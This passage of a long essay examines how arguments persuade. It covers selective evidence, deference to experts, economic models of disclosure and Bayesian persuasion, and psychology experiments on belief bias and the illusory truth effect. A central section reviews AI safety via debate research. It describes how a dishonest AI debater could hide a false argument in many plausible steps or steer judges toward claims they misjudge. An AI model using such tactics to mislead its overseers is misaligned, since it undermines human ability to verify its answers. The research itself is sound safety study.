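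But each study she didn't examine has an even chance of being flawed, which reduces its likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.4. If she allows for this, she ends up at 59%, almost exactly where she began. Uneven scrutiny does no harm here as long as she remembers which studies she hasn't checked. People probably forget, because an argument they accepted easily doesn't feel unchecked.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use a feeling of clarity as a signal that they have investigated a subject enough. The feeling comes with understanding, but anyone who can produce it without the understanding can make people stop investigating too soon. A conspiracy theory can do this well because it explains many events quickly and its inventor doesn't have to get the details right. A fitness tracker's step count can make health seem clearer than it is.

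Nguyen's argument is also a problem for Moore's reply and Fantl's principle, because both rely on the listener's confidence in what she already believes, and somebody may have manufactured that confidence. Real understanding feels clear too, and the experiments on ease of processing discussed later bear on how far that feeling misleads. The listener can still ask whether her theory would have explained the opposite event just as easily. If so, its explanation of what happened is no evidence for it. She can't run such checks on everything she believes, and Nguyen says in later work that limited beings must take shortcuts and trust one another.

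### Wrong starting beliefs and the choice of experts

Keeping one's prior is a good policy for people whose priors are good. Suppose a woman gives a true claim a 10% chance, then hears five independent, unselected arguments for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. She should now give it a 78% chance. If she wrongly decides that she can't judge such arguments at all, she stays at 10% however many good ones she hears. Alexander notices this problem when he says that, in some circles, "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird.

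Fantl's principle has a related weakness. Someone who is confident in a false belief will think she knows it is true, and will dismiss the argument that could have corrected her. The principle doesn't entitle her to keep the belief, because nobody can know something false, but she will think it does.

Alexander recommends both keeping one's prior and deferring to experts, but these are different policies. A woman who grew up among astrologers will go on believing in astrology if she keeps her prior, but will give it up if she defers to astronomers. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Fantl quotes, holds that where expert opinion is available, people should not make up their own minds without first becoming experts.

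She still has to decide which experts to trust, since astrologers will also claim to be experts. This is often easier than answering the original question, because she doesn't need to follow astronomers' calculations to see whether their eclipse predictions come true. It is harder in ancient history, where few predictions can be publicly checked.

Suppose one group of experts is right 90% of the time and a rival group 30% of the time, and a layperson must choose which to defer to. If she picks the better group four times in five, she will be right 78% of the time. If she picks by tossing a coin, that falls to 60%. If her upbringing leads her to the worse group nine times in ten, it falls to 36%, which is worse than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Deference therefore replaces the problem of judging the argument with the problem of choosing experts, which some people can solve,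 but it may make things worse for the people who most need correcting.

Even the relevant experts can be wrong together. In the comments under *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics wrote that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented, and he gave no reasons. The student wondered whether Butler's Catholicism explained his vote or whether he was just lucky. He may have rejected an argument he couldn't refute because he was sure its conclusion was wrong.

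Alexander admires how medicine handles the difficulty. Doctors distrust any single study, however plausible, and rely on institutions that sift through many. But he grants that only people who follow arguments wherever they lead can discover that something basic is wrong, even though they are more likely than others to end up believing Velikovsky. Outsiders who defer to experts depend on some of the experts being people like this. If the experts also refused every argument against what they had learned, their agreement would show only what their teachers believed.

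## Models of speakers who choose what to show

A buyer who knows that a clever arguer has picked his facts can allow for it, but the arguer can plan for that. Economists have worked out what happens when both sides reason well and know what the other wants. More recently, computer scientists have studied what a judge can learn from two AI systems that argue against each other.

### What silence reveals

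Suppose a seller knows the grade of a used car, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and all five grades are equally likely. He can prove the grade by showing an inspector's certificate or say nothing, but he can't forge a certificate. The better the buyer thinks the car is, the more she will pay.

If every seller kept quiet about his grade, on a scale of 1 to 5, the buyer would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then mean a grade between 1 and 3, or 2 on average, so a seller with a 3 would do better to show his too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the seller with a 2 also shows his. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing his certificate, so the buyer can infer his grade from his silence. The economist Paul Milgrom proved a general version of this result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). A buyer who assumes the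 worst about anything the seller withholds learns everything, even though disclosure is voluntary.

The result holds only if the buyer knows that the seller has a certificate, that showing it costs him nothing and that he wants her to think well of the car. She also has to draw the right conclusion from silence. If she ignores it and values every car whose certificate she hasn't seen at 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will keep quiet and she will overpay for their cars.

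Buyers also learn less from silence when some sellers have no grade to show. If half of all sellers never had their cars inspected, sellers whose cars were graded 1 or 2 can hide among them. The buyer should then value an uncertified car at (0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7, or about 2.6, where 0.2 is the share of sellers who are hiding a bad grade.

Arguments usually do not meet these conditions, because listeners rarely know what a speaker has left out and few arguments prove their point at a glance the way a certificate does.

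### Choosing what anyone will find out

Milgrom's seller already has the facts, but in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow let the speaker decide which facts anyone will discover. Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and who convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he can choose how to investigate.

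If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out the truth every time, she convicts 30 defendants out of 100. He gets the most convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100, it flags the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

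*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) confirms that no investigation can produce a higher conviction rate. The judge's probabilities after the investigation must average to the 30% she started with. Since she convicts only at 50% or more, she can convict at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of defendants.

Nobody has deceived the judge. She knows how the test works, and she correctly gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 7/3. But the investigation has changed 60 verdicts out of 100 without making her any more accurate. She wrongly convicts 30 innocent defendants, which is as many errors as she would have made by acquitting everyone, including the 30 who are guilty. A company that must publish all its drug trials but can choose which trials to run is in a similar position to the prosecutor.

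A stricter standard forces the speaker to produce better evidence. If the judge convicts only at 90%, the prosecutor has to cut the share of innocent people he flags from 3/7 to 1/21. Of 100 defendants, he then gets about 33 convicted, about 3 of them wrongly, and the judge is right about 97 instead of 70. A judge who cares only about being right would therefore do better by committing to a higher standard than she thinks necessary.

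The prosecutor's plan is also fragile. It raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 50%, so if she requires 51%, he gets no convictions. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) identifies the model's basic assumption that the speaker knows precisely what the listener wants, and therefore knows her threshold.

### Supplying an interpretation

Sometimes the listener already has the data, and the speaker can only offer an interpretation. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam model this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). Their listener starts with her own interpretation but switches to the speaker's if it makes the data more probable, given her prior beliefs. She then updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as though the new interpretation were correct.

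In an invented example, an investment fund loses money for four years and then makes money for two. An investor assumes that its manager has the same chance of making money every year, and she initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After the six years, she uses Bayes' rule to calculate a 37.5% chance that he will make money next year. Under her assumptions, the probability of this exact sequence of years was 1/105.

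A salesman tells her that the manager changed his method after the fourth year, so only the last two years count. That raises the probability of the sequence to 1/5 × 1/3, or 1/15, which is seven times as high as before. It also raises to 75% the chance that the next year will be good.

The salesman's story fits so well partly because he chose the date of the change after seeing the results. He had five dates to choose from, and if the investor averages over all five, his interpretation fits the results only about 2.6 times as well as hers. If she also thinks that only one manager in ten really changes his method, she should put the chance of a good year at about 44%. The listener in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model makes neither adjustment, so the better fit misleads her.

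But the need to fit the data also limits how far an interpretation can move her. For any claim that she comes to believe more strongly,

P(data, on the speaker's interpretation) ≤ belief before / belief after

By Bayes' rule, her belief afterwards equals her belief before times the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the data. The inequality follows because no probability is greater than 1. An interpretation that raises her belief from 20% to 80% can therefore give the data an overall probability of at most 25%.

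An interpretation that implies the data were bound to happen fits them perfectly but doesn't change the listener's beliefs. That can be very useful to a speaker who needs to explain away awkward facts. It also means that competition between speakers may not help her much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes speakers towards interpretations that fit better, which tends to neutralize the data's effect on her beliefs. Hearing the true interpretation doesn't necessarily protect her either, because real data contain random variation, and an interpretation tailored to the data may fit them better.

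### When opponents have proof

Competition works much better when the speakers can prove what they say. Milgrom and John Roberts studied this case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a rival dealer also has a copy of the car's certificate. If the buyer overrates the car, the rival gains by showing her the certificate, and if she underrates the car, the seller gains by showing it. She ends up with the right grade even if she never thinks about what silence means.

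This requires that, for any mistake the buyer might make, someone with proof wants her to get it right. The condition fails if both dealers sell cars with the same hidden fault, since neither wants to mention it. Also, most disputes continue after someone produces a document.

### Settling hard questions by debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to turn a dispute too complicated for a human judge into one the judge can settle directly. Two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum.

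The debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They stop when one of them has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind.

Counting primes shows how powerful this can be. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She must also say how many of them are below 50 and how many are 50 or above. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she has to lie about at least one of them to reach 26. Bob points to a false count, and Alice must split that range the same way. After at most seven rounds, she is lying about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether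 that one number is prime. For the primes up to a trillion, 40 rounds would be enough.

Irving and colleagues describe the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Let *H*(*q*) be the verdict of a judge who thinks about the question *q* for a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, she can also settle questions of the form

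there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is "yes"

where *x* is an answer that is easy to check but may be hard to find. With two opposed debaters, the form becomes

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* … such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*, …) is "yes"

so Alice has an opening statement that wins whatever Bob replies, provided she continues well. With enough rounds and perfect play, this covers every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A beginner can't evaluate a professional's move, but she can count the score after two perfect players have finished the game.

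The judge needs to read very little of such a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads only that step's position, Alice's result for it, and the two values that went into it. If the computation has N steps, she reads at most log₂ N + 3 bits (zeros or ones).

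For a question a million bits long, they put the total at around 20, the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. Their upper limit for a computation of a trillion steps is 43. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether it would hold for realistic ones.

All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the debaters are perfect and the judge never makes a mistake, the claim follows mathematically, because Bob can always see which part of Alice's answer is false. Irving and colleagues say it has to be tested with real debaters and judges. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes judging a debate's design by how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

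The game also has difficulty with arguments that combine many weak reasons. Bob wins by refuting any one of Alice's points, which is fair if her conclusion depends on every point, but not if each point supports it separately. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They admit that people often judge arguments made of many weak reasons badly.

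### Errors that neither side can find

Bob can find the lie about primes because he can count them himself. But suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and a quick test shows that it isn't without revealing any of its factors. She splits her claim into the claims that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but not which. If the range contains only one factor, he would have to guess the correct half about a thousand times in a row to find it. Here he could show the judge the quick test instead, but a debater who knows that an argument is wrong won't always have such a short proof.

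Beth Barnes described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can spread a false argument over so many plausible steps that neither side can point to the error. The judge can't take Bob's word that there is one, because he could say the same about a long argument that is sound. She also can't tell from the conclusion that something is wrong, as readers of the proof that 2 = 1 can.

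Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023). Alice must follow an explicit procedure that both debaters can carry out in a reasonable time. Bob can then carry it out too and find where her steps differ from his, so the judge has to settle only one small point. The method covers only problems that have such a procedure, and the debaters still have to do all the work. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones and the splitting goes five levels deep, they have to deal with about 9.5 billion claims.

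*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob assign a probability to each of Alice's steps instead of having to find the error. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. If an argument has a hundred steps and neither debater knows where the error is, Bob can assign each step 99%, and Alice knows too little to correct him. Multiplying these as independent probabilities gives the whole argument only a 37% chance of being correct.

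This works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on small errors in Bob's numbers. If he had given each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would have had a 90% chance.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two further drawbacks. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so it may fail on a particular one, and Bob's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what Alice does. The protocol proposed in the paper removes both drawbacks.

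They illustrate it with a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching her, without knowing which ones are false. But if she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn the result, and his chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. The rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses.

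The general measure of sensitivity, written *ρ*, is roughly 4 for the argument from 66 papers, and for a chain in which every step must hold, it equals the number of steps. If every claim in a debate has a sensitivity of at most *ρ* and the debate goes *d* levels deep, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least

1 / *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>

With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so he would need about 3,000 repetitions of the debate for a 95% chance, which is still far fewer than 9.5 billion checks.

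Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only collect human judgments and can't examine how people reach them. Their method therefore saves nothing when every step of a 99-part argument is essential, and the problem Barnes described remains for long chains. An honest Alice can also lose with a true answer if every argument she can find for it is too sensitive.

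### When the judge is wrong

These proofs assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. This assumption matters because, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes, an opponent who exposes a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examine this weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of simple claims. This would do little harm if debates ended on claims picked at random. But if the judge's errors are independent, a dishonest debater who can steer towards any of 50 claims has a 92% chance of having at least one that she gets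 wrong. Voudouris and colleagues therefore care about the worst claim a debater can reach, which is hard to predict from a judge's average accuracy.

They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Irving and colleagues had already proposed taking a majority vote among several judges. If seven judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. But a dishonest debater would look for claims that mislead most people, and if each judge has only a 30% chance of being right about such a claim, the majority is right about 13% of the time.

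Adding judges also does little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that judges' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of copies of one AI model, and about 0.7 in juries of copies of another. According to a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 reduce the random variation in their average vote about as much as 1.04 independent judges would.

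## Experiments on what makes claims and arguments seem true

Adding people to a jury helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Psychologists have found several features of claims and arguments that push most people's judgments in the same direction, whether or not the claim is true or the argument valid. Such a feature might make people worse at telling good claims and arguments from bad ones, or it might just make them more likely to accept both.

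### Believable conclusions

The premises "No addictive things are inexpensive" and "Some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everybody knows this is true. The premises could still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard used arguments like these in 1983. They combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and asked participants whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the share of arguments that participants accepted in the first experiment:

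| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

People accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but equally often when it was believable. Most theories over the next three decades therefore held that believability affects how well people reason. One theory was that people check only the conclusions they doubt and accept believable ones without checking.

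But comparing these gaps can be misleading. Suppose a woman's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones is fixed at a *d′* of 0.65. If she accepts 40% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, she will accept about 65% of the valid ones, a gap of 25 points. Now suppose believable conclusions make her more willing to accept any argument, so that she accepts 85% of the invalid ones. She will then accept about 95% of the valid ones. The gap shrinks to 10 points because acceptance can't go above 100%, even though her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed.

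Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants rated how sure they were that each argument was valid or invalid. Their measure of how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, which works like *d′*, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. The results were about seven times as probable under a model in which the true difference was practically zero as under one that left its size open. On average, then, believability changed how readily people said "valid" but not how well they told the two kinds of argument apart.

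The 1983 figures don't fit this account very well, because *d′* is 0 for believable conclusions and 1.3 for unbelievable ones. But pooling answers from different people and arguments can distort these values, and 22 studies should carry more weight than a single experiment.

People also differed in a way the average doesn't show. In one of the studies, 182 participants also answered three trick questions. One asks how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. (The answer is 100, not 5.) Participants who got at least one question right had a *d′* of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For those who got none right, the values were 0.49 and 0.55. So the better reasoners were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, while the others were poor at it in both cases.

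Telling people to be more suspicious of conclusions they already believe will make most of them reject more invalid arguments, but also more valid ones. To become more accurate, they need to get better at logic in general. People whom Trippas and colleagues recruited online picked the valid argument from a pair only 64% of the time, even when the arguments were abstract and they had no prior beliefs about the conclusions.

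When people judge whether a conclusion is true, they should take into account what they already believe, as they do when they reject the proof that 2 = 1. It would then be sensible to hold believable conclusions to a lower standard. But the experimenters had asked only whether the arguments were valid, so the participants were wrong to apply that lower standard.

The habit of judging an argument by its conclusion does harm outside the laboratory if it makes people count the same belief twice. Suppose a man is 80% sure of a claim and hears a worthless argument for it. He gives the argument a likelihood ratio of 3 only because he already believes the conclusion, and his confidence rises to 92%.

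### Arguments that only look valid

The believability of a conclusion and the validity of an argument each interfere with people's judgments of the other. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016) asked 45 students to judge some arguments by their logic and others by whether the conclusion fitted what they knew about the world. When logic and belief conflicted, accuracy on the simplest arguments fell from 97% to 73% for logic judgments and from 93% to 63% for belief judgments. Some psychologists have taken results like these as evidence that people have an intuitive sense of logic.

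The intuition may depend mostly on wording. For example, the argument "If the tumor disappears then the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumor disappeared" is invalid, because the first premise doesn't rule out other ways of being cured. But the second premise and the conclusion repeat the two halves of the first premise, just as they would in a valid argument. If the first premise says "grows" instead of "disappears", the argument is still invalid, but the conclusion no longer matches the first premise.

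Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, gave students arguments of both kinds before and after a short course in logic. In their second experiment, with 130 students, those judging validity accepted matching invalid arguments more often than non-matching ones, by an estimated 93 points before the course and 21 points after it. When the students judged believability instead, matching raised acceptance by about 55 points overall, and the course made no reliable difference.

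People can learn to spot a fallacy when asked to look for one and still find its conclusion more believable because the words fit together. Validity probably had some influence too, since the corresponding gap between valid and invalid arguments was 72 points.

### Repetition

Repeating a claim makes it seem truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. They asked people to rate how likely statements were to be true, then brought them back two and four weeks later to rate some old statements and some new ones. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, the statements included a true one about Malaysian wives having to join husbands jailed for drunkenness, and the false "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". People rated the statements they had seen before as more likely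 to be true, whether those statements were true or false.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Its estimate of the effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for small studies with disappointing results, which seemed to be missing from the literature. An effect of that size would raise the share of statements people accept from 50% when the statements are new to roughly 64% when they are repeated. An earlier meta-analysis of 51 studies found an effect of 0.39 to 0.50, depending on the method.

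The effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between studies. Repetition therefore seems to work much like believability, by making people more likely to judge any statement true, whether or not it is. If a speaker can repeat true and false claims equally often, repetition gives the true ones little or no advantage.

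*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, describes experiments in which repetition made statements seem truer even when participants knew better. According to *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, participants in the second experiment judged 176 statements, half of them true and half false. Half were likely to be familiar, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and the rest were more obscure, such as the false claim that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett. Participants had already seen half of the statements in an earlier phase.

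If someone accepts a familiar falsehood 10% of the time, a shift of average size from repetition would raise that to about 18%, so they would still usually reject it. Reviewers disagree about whether repetition makes extremely implausible statements more believable. Ye and colleagues say it doesn't reliably do so, while *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites studies that found the effect even for highly implausible ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth increased with the number of repetitions.

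What people do when they first see a claim matters more than general warnings do. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, the effect was 0.42 when people first did a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting the statements were, but only 0.10 when they first judged whether the statements were true. Warning people that some of the statements might be false, without saying which, made no reliable difference. When particular statements were marked as false, people on average then rated them as less true than new ones. The benefit of judging truth first seems to disappear after about two days.

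### Why ease feels like truth

The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and that people take this ease, or "processing fluency", as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* lists other things that make a claim easier to process, such as being easy to imagine or being printed in a colour that stands out from the background. But the evidence for these is weaker than for repetition. According to *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, experiments that varied the visual contrast of statements have had mixed results.

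Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation either, because a statement seems truer even to people who have only seen the same claim in different words. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, so the claim seems to fit with what the person already knows. The two theories are compatible, since well-connected ideas should also be easier to process.

These experiments partly support Nguyen's worry about manufactured clarity. They show that a feeling of ease can come from a source unrelated to truth. But they mostly measure ratings of single sentences, and don't test whether people stop investigating a subject because a theory makes it seem clear.

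The main reply is that ease is often a good sign. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. People also try to get their news from reliable sources, so they may hear true claims more often than false ones. Suppose a person hears 30% of true claims more than once, but only 10% of false ones. Hearing a claim again then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise the person's confidence in it from 50% to 75%. If we loosely treat the rise from 50% to 64% in the example above as a change in confidence, it corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.8. On these invented figures, participants gave repetition less weight than it deserves in ordinary life.

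There is evidence that people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* says only that a link between ease and truth in everyday life "seems reasonable to assume". It also notes that advertisers can exploit the habit by repeating misleading claims.

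Participants also had a reason to ignore repetition. Hearing a claim from two people is better evidence than hearing it from one if each had some independent way of knowing it. In these experiments, the same experimenter presented the statements both times and chose which to repeat without regard to their truth, so the second presentation added no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1). Ease of processing may be a sensible cue to truth in general, but people seem to keep using it even when they could work out that it is uninformative.

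### Irrelevant science

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and others were circular restatements of the finding. The researchers added a sentence of neuroscience to half of them. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes this addition as irrelevant because it mainly translated what the description had already said into neuroscientific terms. People without advanced training still found explanations more satisfying with the addition, which raised ratings of the circular ones most. Neuroscience experts did not share this preference.

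That result suggested that the jargon was hiding the faults in bad explanations. A later series of experiments by Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), with 385 students, instead supports the view that the jargon makes people more generous in general. In the first experiment, irrelevant neuroscience raised the students' ratings of both good and circular explanations. Adding pictures of brains had no further effect.

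The failure of the pictures matters because an earlier, widely cited study had found that brain images made scientific claims more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* reports that two reviews and several other studies have failed to replicate that finding. There is better evidence that neuroscientific text makes claims more convincing, but it doesn't have this effect on every audience. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024), a class of undergraduates who were given similar material gave their highest ratings to good explanations without the neuroscience.

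People also prefer explanations that are longer, that mention more causes or that give the phenomenon an empty label. All of these preferences could have a reasonable origin. A real explanation of a mental process may well involve the brain, and people who understand a subject can usually say more about it and know its technical terms. A layperson who can't judge the explanation itself may do better by relying on such signs than by guessing. But someone who has noticed that these signs work can add them to a bad explanation as easily as to a good one.

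### Profound-sounding nonsense and confident speakers

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound meaningless sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that string impressive words together at random. The average rating in the first study was 2.6, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". People who did better on tests of analytic thinking tended to give lower ratings.

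Some people might call everything profound, so later studies in the series included well-known motivational sayings, which do mean something. The more analytic participants were better at telling these from the nonsense, so they were not just harder to impress. But calling a sentence profound is different from believing it, and the nonsense sentences make no definite claim to believe. A charitable reader who assumes that the writer meant something may also supply her own meaning. The study is better evidence that vague language can impress people than that it can persuade them of any particular claim.

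Confidence is a more useful cue because it often reflects what a speaker knows. In Trippas, Thompson and Handley's experiment with 45 students, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3. Their confidence averaged 2.50 on problems where logic and belief agreed and 2.35 where they conflicted, while accuracy fell from 92% to 68%. A listener who knew only how confident the students were would have learned something about which answers to trust, but would have badly underestimated the difference in accuracy.

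Listeners find confident speakers more credible, but they can hold that confidence against a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people read testimony from witnesses who differed in how sure they were. When a witness got a detail wrong, he lost more credibility if he had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. This is a sensible way to treat confidence, but it works only when listeners find out about the errors, so a speaker whose claims nobody checks can sound certain about everything without losing credibility.

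### How the choice of items affects the result

To measure how much a feature of a claim or argument influences people's judgments, an experimenter has to remove the feature's usual correlation with truth. Evans and colleagues used equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so believability was no guide to validity. This design can show that people rely on believability, but not how often doing so misleads them, which depends on the arguments they normally encounter.

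Suppose that half of the arguments people meet are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones but only 30% of the invalid ones have believable conclusions. If people accepted each kind of argument at the rates in the 1983 experiment, they would judge about 77% of arguments correctly. The experiment used equal numbers of each combination of validity and believability, and with that mix the same rates give only about 60% correct judgments. The 90% and 30% are invented, and the experiments don't show what the real figures are.

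Research on repetition has a similar problem. Experimenters usually choose statements that participants are unlikely to know, so repetition can have a larger effect. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for these standard statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. They suggest the difference may be partly because researchers who used headlines had not systematically chosen ambiguous ones.

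The laboratory figures may therefore exaggerate how often these cues mislead people in ordinary life, but they can understate the danger from a speaker who knows about the cues. Participants in the 1983 study correctly judged 8% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so someone who wanted to mislead them would show them only arguments of that kind.

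## Experiments on how well people pick the better argument

Most of those experiments varied one feature at a time, such as whether a conclusion was believable. A reader comparing two real arguments has to deal with all such features at once, but can also use any sound reasoning the arguments contain. Researchers can measure how well people choose by collecting arguments about problems with known answers and counting how often people prefer the argument for the right answer.

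### Choosing between two written arguments

Marcoci and colleagues ran the most direct test. They gave teams of 5 to 21 people 48 hours to solve a range of problems, from logic puzzles to working out where a photograph was taken. The teams wrote 279 rationales for their answers, averaging 162 words. Then 218 untrained people recruited online read a problem with two teams' rationales and chose the one that justified its answer better. When the answers differed in accuracy, they chose the rationale for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time. Six experts, who had all taught logic, did so 74.4% of the time.

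The experts' rate corresponds to odds of about 2.9 to 1, compared with 1.6 to 1 for the novices. If someone gives one of two answers a 20% chance of being the more accurate, learning that a novice preferred its rationale should raise that to 29%, and learning that an expert did should raise it to 42%. The experts judged only nine of the problems, which were somewhat easier for the novices than the others. On those nine, the novices were right 66% of the time and the experts 76%.

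The averages conceal large differences between problems:

| Problem | Teams' average score | Novices chose the better rationale | Experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix puzzle (complete a visual pattern) | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Criticizing an argument, first problem | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Identifying the source of a text | 17% | 74% | not tested |
| Estimating the number of sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% | not tested |
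| Simple probability problem | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Criticizing an argument, second problem | 86% | 36% | not tested |

The 98% on the matrix puzzle may have little to do with judging arguments, because anyone who can solve the puzzle can see which rationale gives the right answer. Readers most needed a good argument on the probability problem, which almost every team got wrong, but even the experts did no better than chance. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results, though. Few teams identified the source of the text, yet novices usually recognized the better rationale. On the second problem about criticizing an argument, most teams were right, but novices preferred the worse rationale almost two-thirds of the time.

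Readers also seem to have shared some of their mistakes. Two novices who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time, and two experts 81%, so readers agreed with each other more often than they were right. That couldn't happen if at least half of all readers would choose the better rationale in every pair, because only being right together would then raise their agreement above chance. The agreement figures also include pairs whose answers were equally accurate. Unless the agreement came mainly from those pairs, most readers must prefer the worse rationale in some of the others, where asking more readers doesn't help.

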